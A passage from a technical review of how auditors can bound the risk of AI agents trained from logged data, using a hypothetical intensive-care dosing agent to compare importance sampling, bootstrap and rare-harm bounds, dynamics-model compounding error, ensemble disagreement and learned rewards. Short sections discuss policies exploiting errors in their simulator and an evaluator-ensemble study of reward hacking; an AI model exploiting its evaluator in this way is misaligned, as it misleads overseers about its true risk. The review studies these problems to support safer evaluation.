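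Capping doesn't give a reliable upper bound, since the true value may be far above the capped average. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) warns that the method cannot naively supply upper bounds. The auditor should therefore put a lower bound on the probability of avoiding harm instead of directly putting an upper bound on the probability of harm.

### Bootstrap bounds and repeated tests

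A bootstrap gives tighter bounds but no firm guarantee. The auditor draws n episodes at random from the log, with replacement, and computes the estimate. The auditor repeats this about 2,000 times and takes a value near the 5th percentile of the estimates as the lower bound.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared the capped bound with the bootstrap on artificial heavy-tailed data, using 100,000 trials and sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The capped bound was never wrong, so it was more cautious than necessary. The bootstrap was wrong in about 5% of trials, as intended, and *Bootstrapping with Models* cites a roughly tenfold saving in data from using it. However, the bootstrap's error rate can exceed 5% for some distributions, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "semi-safe".

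Bootstrapping has a serious weakness when harm is rare. If the log contains no harm, every resample contains none either, so the bootstrap's upper limit on the estimated harm probability is exactly zero, whether the log holds 100 episodes or 100,000. It is also unsafe to rely on the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) reports that this simpler approach gave poor confidence intervals.

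Any of these bounds can also fail if a developer tests many policies on the same data. A test with a 5% error rate may wrongly approve one bad policy in 20, so a bad one will probably pass eventually. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the chance of at least one wrong approval in k tests from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the error rate of each test. With 20 tests at 5%, that limit is 100%. The original paper avoids repeated testing by choosing one candidate using part of the data and testing it once on the rest, returning "No Solution Found" if it fails. A regulator would need to know how many candidates the developer had tested before submitting one.

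### Estimating the whole distribution of returns

An auditor may want a tail measure such as CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes, instead of the probability of one event. Chandak and colleagues obtain it by estimating the whole distribution of returns. For any level v, the estimated probability that the target policy's return is v or less is

F̂(v) = (sum of the weights of episodes with return ≤ v) / n

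They compute upper and lower bounds on this probability at several values of v, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Since the true curve never falls as v rises, these bounds form a band that contains the whole curve with 95% confidence. The auditor then finds the worst curve inside the band for each measure. The resulting limits on the mean, the median, CVaR and any other measure all hold at once with that confidence.

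Like other forms of importance sampling, the method needs coverage and known action probabilities and does poorly over long horizons. In simulated tests, the bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than those on the median. The basic bounds also failed when simulated users' interests drifted over time. An auditor who assumes that no point on the curve will shift by more than ε can widen the band by ε. But this adds ε to the upper limit on harm, so an auditor who allows for a shift of one percentage point can never show that a risk is below 1%.

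For agents that make a single decision, Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give an explicit limit on the error at every point of the curve:

ε = 4w_max ln(4/δ) / n + 2√(2w₂ ln(4/δ) / n)

Here w_max is the largest weight and w₂ is the mean squared weight. The error in the mean is at most εD, where D is the range of possible returns, and the error in CVaR over the worst share α is at most εD/α. For 100,000 patients, if the cautious agent would make just one decision for each, the formula puts the curve within about two percentage points, so the average could be off by up to 4 points. The error could be 78 points for the worst 5% of outcomes and about 390 for the worst 1%, which is almost twice the range of possible returns.

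*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) still uses this class of measures, and CVaR has the same multiplier there. The class excludes value-at-risk, because a tiny error in the curve can change a percentile by a large amount.

In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment for Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022) used a doubly robust estimate of the curve to extend the approach to sequences of decisions. They also proved that no method can improve on the estimate's worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

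### Prediction intervals for individual patients

The bounds so far describe a whole population. Taufiq points out that they may be too wide to be informative because they do not adapt to a patient's characteristics. His alternative uses conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to build an interval for a new case. In the standard version, a hospital fits a model on some patients and measures its errors on others. If 90% of those errors are below 15 points, the interval for the next patient is the prediction plus or minus 15, with a small correction for the sample size.

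This works if the next patient resembles the earlier ones, but a new policy changes the treatments and therefore the outcomes. Taufiq corrects for this by giving more weight to errors on outcomes that would be more common under the new policy. The method covers single decisions and assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. With the correct weights, the interval contains the outcome for at least 90% of new patients, even if the prediction model is poor. In practice the weights come from a fitted model of outcomes, and errors in that model weaken the guarantee.

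The 90% coverage is an average over patients, so it could be much lower for one subgroup. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the other 10% of outcomes are. If 1% of patients die, every death could fall outside its interval without violating the guarantee. A 99.9% interval would be more useful, but even if the policy stayed the same, it would need at least 999 patients in the set used to measure errors.

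### What the absence of harm can prove

Often the log contains no example of the harm. If the probability of harm per episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would have produced at least one case with more than 95% probability, so 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. At this confidence level, showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1% of episodes takes about 300 episodes without harm, and fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

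That calculation applies to the policy that produced the episodes. Replacing n with the effective sample size (ESS) extends it to a different policy, but can give an unjustified limit when the ESS is estimated from a sample. For the cautious agent, 100,000 logged episodes have an ESS of about 55,000, which gives a limit of about 0.005%. For the bold agent, the true ESS of 0.8 correctly gives no limit, but a typical sample gives a misleading ESS of about 30, and therefore a limit of 10%.

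The shortcut has no guarantee. Suppose organ damage occurs in every patient who receives nine or ten intensive treatments and in nobody else. The clinicians almost never give that many, so about two archives in three would contain no harm. The bold agent would still injure 38% of its patients. The cautious agent would injure 0.014%, which is also above its supposed limit.

An auditor who knows both policies exactly can do better. For a typical archive of 100,000 episodes with no recorded harm, the 3/n rule limits harm under the clinicians to 0.003%. In the worst case, all of that harm falls on the treatment histories with the largest weights, so adding up those weights gives a valid limit for the new agent. The table compares the methods for such an archive.

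| Upper limit on the probability of harm | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 22% | no limit |
| Capped weights | 1% | 75% |
| 3/n with worst-case weights | 0.065% | 48% |
| 3/ESS, using the sample's ESS (no guarantee) | 0.005% | 10% |
| **Actual harm in the example** | **0.014%** | **38%** |

The logged data can support a useful upper bound on the cautious agent's risk of rare and severe harm, but the valid bounds for the bold agent are too high to help decide whether to run a trial.

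If the harm follows only from actions that are absent from the logs, the shortcut can fail even when the ESS is high. For example, an agent might copy the clinicians for 90% of patients and give the other 10% a drug that the hospital has never used. Every logged episode then has the same weight, 0.9, so the ESS is the full 100,000 and the shortcut gives a limit of 0.003%. If the drug is always fatal, the true rate of harm is 10%. The worst-case calculation also fails, because it assumes coverage.

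The capped bound remains valid here. Thomas and colleagues prove that when returns are never negative, missing actions can only lower the expected weighted return. With a score of 1 for avoiding harm, the missing 10% of patients count as if they had all been harmed, so the upper limit on harm is just above 10%. More records of the same kind would not lower this limit, so the hospital would need evidence about the drug from another source.

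### Learning from records with few violations

Recent work tries to train safe agents from logged data, mostly with simulated robots. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the training data. They learn a safety score from comparisons between short clips and use it to select episodes. They then check a random sample of 200 episodes, each labeled by whether it exceeded a cost budget. The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 90% over the draw of that sample, the procedure will not certify a selection in which more than 25% of episodes are unsafe. They then train a policy to imitate the selected episodes.

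The procedure certified four of 15 tasks. With a limit of 10% unsafe episodes it certified almost none, and with 5% it certified none. The trained policies stayed within the budget on average in 12 of the 15 tasks, including most of those without a certificate. When the researchers ran the policies in the simulator and pooled the tasks, they could put an upper bound of about 22% on the share of episodes over budget, a rate that would be unacceptable in most medical settings.

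Safe data also did not guarantee a safe policy. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Policies trained exclusively on safe episodes exceeded the budget in three of 20 tasks. Haroon and Fleming also found that certificates are less reliable when the procedure rarely issues them. In one task, it certified fewer than 1% of repeated samples, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The 10% error limit still held because it applies to all attempts, including those where the procedure refused to issue a certificate.

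Data with no violations can still contain states that would have led to one. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that a person stops just before they hit an obstacle. The last recorded state looks safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision if the person had not stepped in. An algorithm trained on these records has no example of that collision.

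Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from outside the log. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a deliberately broad rule for labelling states unsafe, and a learned dynamics model simulates what might follow from the recorded states. The researchers removed the unsafe data from 17 simulated tasks, except for up to 100 samples per task that they kept to check the rule. Six existing methods each met the safety limit on between zero and three tasks. Adding PROCO to three of these methods raised their totals from 2 to 8, from 1 to 12 and from 0 to 15.

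This is a large improvement, but the limit allowed an average of ten unsafe steps per episode, and the best version still averaged about six. The three methods also lost between half and about 70% of their reward. Each test used 20 episodes per trained policy, and even 20 episodes without a violation would leave a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance of a violation in an episode. PROCO gives no such bound. One of its theorems assumes that the true dynamics always lie within the range of the learned models' predictions, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that such exact accuracy is rare in practice.

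### Can conservative bounds reject bad agents?

One reply is that conservative bounds from these methods could still keep bad agents out of trials, and the trials could then decide which agents to approve. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) proposes a test of this kind, which a new policy passes only if a bootstrap lower bound on its value exceeds the value of the existing policy. Each attempt uses fresh test data. Ordinary estimates tend to exaggerate a policy's value, so the test should stop many policies that would otherwise look good.

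However, the bold agent would fail a 1% harm limit even if it were perfectly safe. A deployment test like this mainly selects agents that behave like the clinicians, and it could delay a treatment that would save lives.

Showing that an agent is dangerous requires a lower bound on harm, which sometimes takes very little data. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to examine patients who received exactly eight intensive treatments. A typical archive has about seven such patients. Suppose all seven suffered organ damage. If the true rate of damage among such patients were below 65%, all seven would be injured less than 5% of the time. The bold agent would give exactly eight treatments to 30% of its patients, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it would injure at least about 20% of all its patients. The same archive could never have shown that the agent was safe. Taufiq similarly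 uses bounds that allow for unrecorded causes to show where computer models of patients are wrong, without trying to certify that they are right.

This kind of rejection works only for harms that appear in the records. If damage begins at nine treatments instead of eight, two-thirds of the archives contain no injured patient, and the bold agent passes.

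## How do small errors in a dynamics model grow over a simulated episode?

When the archive contains too few patients who received nine or ten intensive treatments, an auditor can try to simulate such patients. A dynamics model learns from single decisions, and 100,000 ten-step episodes contain a million of them. The auditor can then chain the model's predictions into courses of treatment that no clinician ever gave. But every prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, so errors can build up, which researchers call compounding error.

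### From records to a simulated outcome

A model-based estimate takes five steps:

1. Train a model, usually a neural network, on every recorded step to predict the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action.
2. Start a rollout from the first recorded state of a real patient.
3. Let the target policy choose an action, draw the next state from the model's probabilities, and repeat from there until the episode ends.
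4. Score the rollout with the reward (assumed here to be known, not learned), or note whether the harm occurred.
5. Repeat for many patients and average the results.

Rollouts take little compute, so the auditor can run a million of them and get a very narrow confidence interval. That interval reflects only the chance variation between rollouts. It estimates the policy's value in the model, not in the hospital, so it would be just as narrow if the model were badly wrong.

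### A bound on the error

The standard bound applies when each predicted transition is off by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. For example, if a patient can only improve or deteriorate, and the model predicts a 6% chance of deterioration when the true chance is 5%, the total variation is 0.01.

Imagine a real patient and a simulated copy who start in the same state under the same agent. The true and predicted probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can pair the random draws in such a way that both patients move to the same next state with at least that probability. After t transitions they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which means that they have separated with probability at most tε. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, separated patients can differ by at most 1 at each step. The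 first reward depends on no predicted transition, the second on one, and so on. The error in the total reward over H steps is therefore at most

0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps, but 49.5 out of 100 for a hundred steps.

Kearns and Singh introduced the first result of this kind, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that such bounds overcount, because patients who have already separated cannot separate again. Using (1 − ε)ᵗ instead of the simpler tε gives

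H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε

For a hundred steps, this reduces the limit from 49.5 to 36.6. With a discount factor γ, the classic and improved bounds are

γε/(1 − γ)² and γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, they come to 99 and about 50, out of a maximum return of 100.

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches the improved bound, so no general bound can be lower. In a medical version of this case, every real patient stays well and earns a reward of 1 at each step, but the model moves 1% of well patients at each step into a state that earns nothing and that they never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how developers train the model.

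The same argument is more discouraging when the harm is rare. The error in its estimated probability can grow by up to ε per transition, reaching about 9.6 percentage points after ten transitions when ε is 1%. If the true risk were 0.1%, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

Even a very accurate model can miss a harm. Suppose that each transition carries a 0.1% chance of death and the model leaves death out. Its ε is 0.001, but no simulated patient dies, while about 1% of real patients would die over ten transitions. Keeping the error over ten transitions below 0.1 percentage points would require an ε of about 0.0001. Ruling out a missing outcome that rare takes about 30,000 records of the same action in the same state, by the 3/n rule. The auditor would need that many for every situation the agent might reach, unless records from similar patients can be pooled.

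### Stable and unstable systems

Total variation treats two different states as completely different, even if they differ only by a tenth of a point of blood pressure. For measurements like these, a bound on distance is often more useful. Let ε now be the largest distance between the predicted and true next states, and suppose that the system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L at each step. The error after any step is then at most ε plus L times the previous error, so after k steps it is at most

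ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the bound in this form. L is a Lipschitz constant, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) showed is central to errors over several steps. The table shows how much the bound depends on L.

| L | Limit after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
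|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (differences shrink) | ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| 1 (differences persist) | ε | 10ε | 50ε |
| 1.2 (differences grow) | ε | 26ε | 45,000ε |

In an audit, L has to describe the patient and the agent together. If the agent switches to intensive treatment whenever blood pressure falls below a threshold, a tiny prediction error near the threshold changes the treatment, and the simulated patient may then follow a very different course.

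Stability also limits the error in the return. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds this error for deterministic systems run under the policy that collected the data. The bound is proportional to γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γη)], where η plays the same role as L but for the policy and model together. With γ = 0.99, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 makes the bound about 50 times smaller.

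Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much stability matters in practice. They built artificial systems with three state variables and set each system's eigenvalue, which plays a similar role to L. Disturbances die out if the eigenvalue is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For each system, they trained networks on 100 episodes and measured the error on 100 others. In clearly stable systems, the error levelled off after a few steps. Accuracy fell quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 the error diverged too fast to compute. Random noise raised the level of the error without making it grow faster, and going from 3 to 81 state variables made little difference once the researchers controlled for stability.

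They also studied three simulated robots and recordings from two real ones, a 27-gram quadrotor and a four-legged walker. No type of model was consistently the most accurate. By the time the error levelled off, the predictions were usually useless for controlling the robot. On the artificial systems, always predicting zero worked about as well as the neural network. An auditor who sees a flat error curve should therefore check that the model beats a constant prediction.

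Compounding error is still an open problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes it as especially severe for rich visual scenes and for robots that touch objects, where a small error in the timing of a contact can change the rest of the episode. Medicine may have similar thresholds. A patient whose body corrects small disturbances behaves like a stable system, but a patient going into shock may not, and is more likely to suffer serious harm.

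### Why the bounds can be far too high

The actual error is often much smaller than these bounds. They set ε to the error at the worst state and action, even if the agent rarely gets there. They also assume that all errors push the reward in the same direction, though in practice some cancel out. The total-variation bound also assumes that once two patients' states diverge, they never match again and the rewards always differ by the maximum amount. If a model of a deterministic system is slightly wrong at every step, its total-variation distance from the true dynamics is 1, so the bound is useless even if the estimated return is almost exact.

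Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that avoids some of this. They measure each error by how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match the true ones, so that near misses count for little. If Wₜ is the average error of this kind in the states that the policy really reaches after t steps, then

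error in value ≤ K × (γW₀ + γ²W₁ + γ³W₂ + …)

where K measures how sharply the estimated value changes between neighbouring states. This replaces the worst error with a typical one. But the average covers states that the target policy would reach in reality, and for a new agent those may be the states missing from the records.

### Leaving the data behind

Developers usually test a dynamics model on held-out recorded steps, which measures its accuracy under the behaviour policy. Suppose a model is perfect until a patient has had eight intensive treatments and completely wrong afterwards. Under the clinicians, only about two transitions in a million start after that point, so the test would show almost no error. About 0.04% of the cautious agent's patients would reach that point before their last decision, compared with 44% of the bold agent's.

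Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, measured a milder version of this with simulated robots that kept learning. They trained each model on data from all of the robot's past policies, then tested it on 1,000 new steps from the current one. The model was accurate on the old data overall but noticeably worse on the new data. Training it to convergence barely helped, but giving more weight to data from policies similar to the current one did. An auditor could weight clinicians' records in the same way, but few records resemble the bold agent's behaviour, which is the same problem that importance sampling has. The policy's departure from the data also adds to the error in theory, and one version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a separate term for it.

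### Policies that exploit the model

The problem gets worse if a developer trains the agent inside the model. Training favours whatever scores well there, including treatments whose effects the model overestimates. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this "model exploitation" and describes it as a central concern.

Choosing the policy that looks best under the model is enough to make its value an overestimate. Suppose 100 policies are all worth exactly 50, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The policy that looks best will appear to be worth about 62.5 on average. Training searches through far more than 100 policies, and once it finds one that the model overvalues, it can move steadily towards policies that exploit the same error.

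*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that if the candidate policies include every small adjustment to some randomised policy, a model too coarse to distinguish some of them must also rank some pair backwards, unless it values them all equally. Restricting the candidates to a short list does not guarantee safety.

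These reversals might be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which a model cannot reverse the ranking of two policies whose true values differ by more than a chosen amount. Lobel and Parr's bound gives a rough version. With ten steps and ε = 0.01, the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.44, so it cannot reverse a ranking when the true values differ by more than 0.88 out of 10. With a hundred steps and the same ε, it could reverse a ranking when they differ by as much as 73 out of 100.

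A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer trained or selected the agent in the model that produced the risk estimate. Estimating the risk with a second model, fitted to different patients, would remove the part of the bias that comes from chance errors in the first model, but not the part that comes from errors both models share, such as those due to a measurement the hospital never recorded.

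### Shorter rollouts and longer predictions

The most common remedy is to start rollouts from recorded states and stop after a few steps. This leaves less time for errors to grow, but the rest of the episode must still be estimated, usually with a fitted Q-function. If only three steps of a ten-step episode are simulated, the estimate for the other seven depends on a function whose bias is hard to detect. Rollouts from later recorded states also start with patients whom clinicians have already treated, and few of those treatments were intensive.

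Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that short rollouts can hurt performance more than long ones. They trained simulated robots on fixed datasets, using 100 dynamics models and rollouts that often lasted 64 to 512 steps. A rollout stopped when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. Lowering this disagreement threshold shortened the rollouts and cut the average score on one set of 12 tasks from 80 to 23, because the value estimates were far too high. The long rollouts also depended on layer normalisation, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions diverged after about ten steps.

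This is good evidence that long rollouts can help train a policy, but weaker evidence about audits, because the scores measure how well the trained robots performed, not how accurately the models predicted that performance. Ni and colleagues also tuned some settings by running the policies in the true environment, which a hospital could not do. And a cautious auditor could not ignore rollouts that stop early, but would have to count each one as a possible harm.

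Xiao and colleagues varied the length of simulated rollouts with the model's accuracy. They tested this in a maze where the model was perfect in three rooms and totally wrong in the fourth. Their method learned to use long rollouts only where the model was accurate, while a method with a fixed rollout length failed.

Another approach is to predict several steps at once, so that the model never uses its own output as input. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared this approach with one-step models for linear systems. One-step models were more accurate in the long run if they could represent the true system. Direct multi-step predictions could be much better if part of the state was hidden, as it usually is in medical records.

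Song and colleagues' model takes a sequence of planned actions, called a chunk, and predicts all the resulting states in one pass. They used it to train simulated humanoids and a real four-legged robot. The robots carry out only the first action of each chunk before planning again, so the prediction describes a fixed plan rather than what the robot will do. An audit using such a model would have the same problem with an agent that adjusts each dose to the patient's response.

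*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, that produces a whole sequence of states at once. It had less compounding error than one-step models. However, it may need more data because it learns from complete episodes, and very few of those resemble the bold agent's. A one-step model, like FQE, can combine pieces of different patients' histories.

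A less drastic change is to predict a learned summary of the state, still one step at a time. *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that this slowed error growth for quadrotors.

### Ensembles and safety margins

All of these methods are meant to reduce the error, but an auditor also needs to know how large it might be. A common approach is to train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting values or training data. If each model predicts probabilities, the spread within a model's predictions represents chance, and the disagreement between models represents epistemic uncertainty. The auditor can run the target policy separately in each model and compare the results. If the estimated risk of death is 1% in one model and 8% in another, averaging the two would hide how little the auditor can tell from the records.

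Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Their algorithm draws many possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a limit, minus a safety margin, in every one of them. With enough draws, at least one version is probably close to the truth. The margin covers the remaining gap:

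margin = ζ × √d × T² × C / σ

Here ζ is the largest gap between that version and the true dynamics, d is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps, C is the largest cost of a step, and σ is the standard deviation of the random noise. With ten steps, four state variables, and a cost of 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, a margin of half a percentage point requires a version that matches the true dynamics everywhere to within σ/40,000. Guaranteeing such a match can take an enormous number of draws.

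The guarantee also requires that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics lie within a known range around a starting model, and that at least one policy is safe for all dynamics in that range. In tests on two simulated control tasks, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. A simplified version with an ensemble of neural networks also kept a real remote-controlled car within its limit.

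The same paper adds up the model's epistemic uncertainty over each step of a rollout. If this total is low enough for every policy that passes the safety check, the predicted rewards and costs are close to the true ones. The total must be smaller for longer episodes. An auditor could use this total to decide whether to trust a rollout, but only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### When all the models are wrong together

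Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose that model j predicts

truth + c + uⱼ

where c is the common error and uⱼ is the model's own. Disagreement depends only on the differences between the uⱼ, because c cancels out. Averaging more models reduces the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out this algebra for models that score responses, and it applies equally to dynamics. In the dosing example, five networks might all extend the same trend from patients with few intensive treatments and put the bold agent's rate of organ damage at 2% to 3%, when it is really 38%.

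Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, observed this kind of failure in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three models to predict what a camera would show next, then changed the conditions partway through 200 test runs. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement among the models fell by about a quarter. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, less than its false-alarm rate of 5%. A change of lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

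Khan and Šiljak concluded that the failure occurred because all three models ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes and so could not detect the new floor. They therefore expect that a more diverse ensemble would not help.

Disagreement between models is more useful in familiar conditions. In the same experiment, it ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but over long rollouts the ranking was little better than chance. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a correlation of 0.68 with five models when the test situations resembled the training data and 0.03 when they did not. One possible cause, which Khan and Šiljak cite from Berger and colleagues, is that simulated episodes can drift back towards situations common in the training data, where the models agree, while the real system goes somewhere else.

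The slippery floor was detectable from the robot's real observations, because the gap between the predicted and actual next camera image roughly doubled. A hospital could monitor the same gap once an agent is treating patients, but before deployment it can compute the gap only for the clinicians' decisions.

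## What changes when the reward is learned as well as the dynamics?

The calculations so far assumed that the auditor could score any simulated episode correctly. That is reasonable when the harm is an event that hospitals record, such as death within 90 days, but much less so for pain, distress or a gradual change in what a user wants. Scoring these requires a function fitted to data, and that function may be wrong in exactly the episodes that a new agent would produce. The audit then combines uncertain estimates of how often each outcome would occur and how bad it would be.

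### How a reward is learned

The simplest way to learn a reward is regression. People or instruments score recorded steps or whole episodes, and a model learns to predict the scores. A reward learned this way can reproduce confounding in the records. If doctors give a treatment mostly to the sickest patients, the fitted reward may penalise the treatment for the effects of their illness.

People often find it easier to compare two episodes than to score one. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual model, in which the probability that an assessor prefers episode A to episode B depends on the difference between their rewards:

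P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A's reward is 2 points higher, the assessor should choose A about 88% of the time. The learning algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

A third source is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert mostly acts well and infers a reward under which the expert's actions would be good choices. Developers can also have a language model read each episode and score it against written instructions. Such a judge can score millions of rollouts cheaply, but it may repeat a misreading in all of them, and using several judges helps only with errors they do not share.

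### Why data can fit several rewards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several rewards can often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that comparisons can fail in this way even if assessors never make a mistake. The two hypothetical policies that both averaged 86 show why. Perfect assessors would always prefer recovery to lasting damage and lasting damage to death. If recovery scores 100 and death −100, those choices are consistent with any damage score between them. At a score of 50, the policy with four deaths in 100 averages 89 and the policy without deaths averages 93. At −50, they average 83 and 79, so the order reverses. Assessors who sometimes disagree provide more information,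 because how often they disagree shows how far apart two outcomes are, but only if the formula above correctly describes their mistakes.

The same paper shows that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect a constant added to the reward at every step. This matters when episodes vary in length, because adding one point per step gives 10 extra points to an agent that keeps patients in intensive care for ten steps and only 4 to one that discharges them after four.

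Thin data create further ambiguity. Suppose one reward subtracts a point for each intensive treatment, while another also subtracts 20 points for each one after the seventh. The two rewards give the clinicians' policy almost the same value, but they differ by 23 points for the bold agent. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to see an episode with at least eight intensive treatments. In 5,000 comparisons of episodes chosen at random from the clinicians' records, fewer than one comparison is expected to include such an episode.

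Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer who wants the best policy needs only a reward with the same best policies as the true one. For example, one can replace r with

λr + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where λ is any positive number and Φ is any bounded function of the state. If Φ is zero when an episode ends, this multiplies every policy's value by λ and shifts all the values by the same amount. The ranking survives, but a limit such as "average harm below one point" loses its meaning. An audit that has to check such a limit therefore needs a more precisely determined reward than training does.

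*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of equally plausible rewards the feasible set, and proposes a robust approach that doesn't require identifying a single reward. An auditor could similarly estimate the agent's value under many plausible rewards and report the spread.

### Bounds from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that spread into a bound. Their method has four steps:

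1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, with the sizes of the weights adding to 1. Without this limit, multiplying all the weights by a constant could make any loss as large as one liked.
2. Draw many sets of weights, favouring those that explain the demonstrations. The method assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(cQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the value of the action if the best policy makes every later decision, and c measures how reliably the expert chooses well.
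3. For each sampled reward, compute the policy's loss, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy under audit.
4. Sort the losses and read off a high percentile, with an allowance for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile.

This percentile is a value-at-risk, but it describes uncertainty about the reward, not variation between patients.

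In tests on 200 random navigation tasks with unknown terrain costs, the bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The bound held in 98% of trials. An older theoretical bound was too high by about 143 with one demonstration, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well as the new bound did with one.

An experiment in a driving simulator compared a safe policy, one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. Loss bounds based on a single demonstration of safe driving ranked the three correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively. A worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because it penalised the largest difference from the demonstration, and the safe policy preferred the right lane while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random.

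The results depend on c. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random, setting c to 50 often produced bounds below the true loss, while values above 1 and up to 10 worked well. A hospital would have to choose c for its clinicians without knowing how often they were wrong. The formula would also lead to wrong inferences about the reward when a clinician withheld intensive treatment because no bed was free.

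Step 3 requires the dynamics or a simulator of them, and the bound assumes that these are correct. The loss is also measured relative to the best policy under the expert's own reward, so a low bound suggests that an agent does nearly as well as possible at what clinicians were trying to achieve, but not that it rarely causes serious harm. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such bounds for the more modest purpose of judging whether a learner has seen enough demonstrations.

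### Estimating what people would say

In many real settings, a person gives one rating after an episode ends. An auditor could assign the whole rating to the last step and use any off-policy estimator, but a reward that arrives only at the end makes importance weights more variable and Q-functions harder to learn. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the rating among the steps. A neural network is trained to output step rewards whose discounted sum matches the rating, and a penalty encourages similar rewards in similar situations. An ordinary estimator then uses those rewards.

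The researchers tested this on four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. A policy adjusted the strength of stimulation every two seconds. The developers' reward penalised a brain signal linked to the disease and strong stimulation, which drains the battery. The human score gave half its weight to the patient's satisfaction and a quarter each to hand speed and tremor. For each patient, they estimated the human score of six new policies and then measured it in more than 100 minutes of clinical testing.

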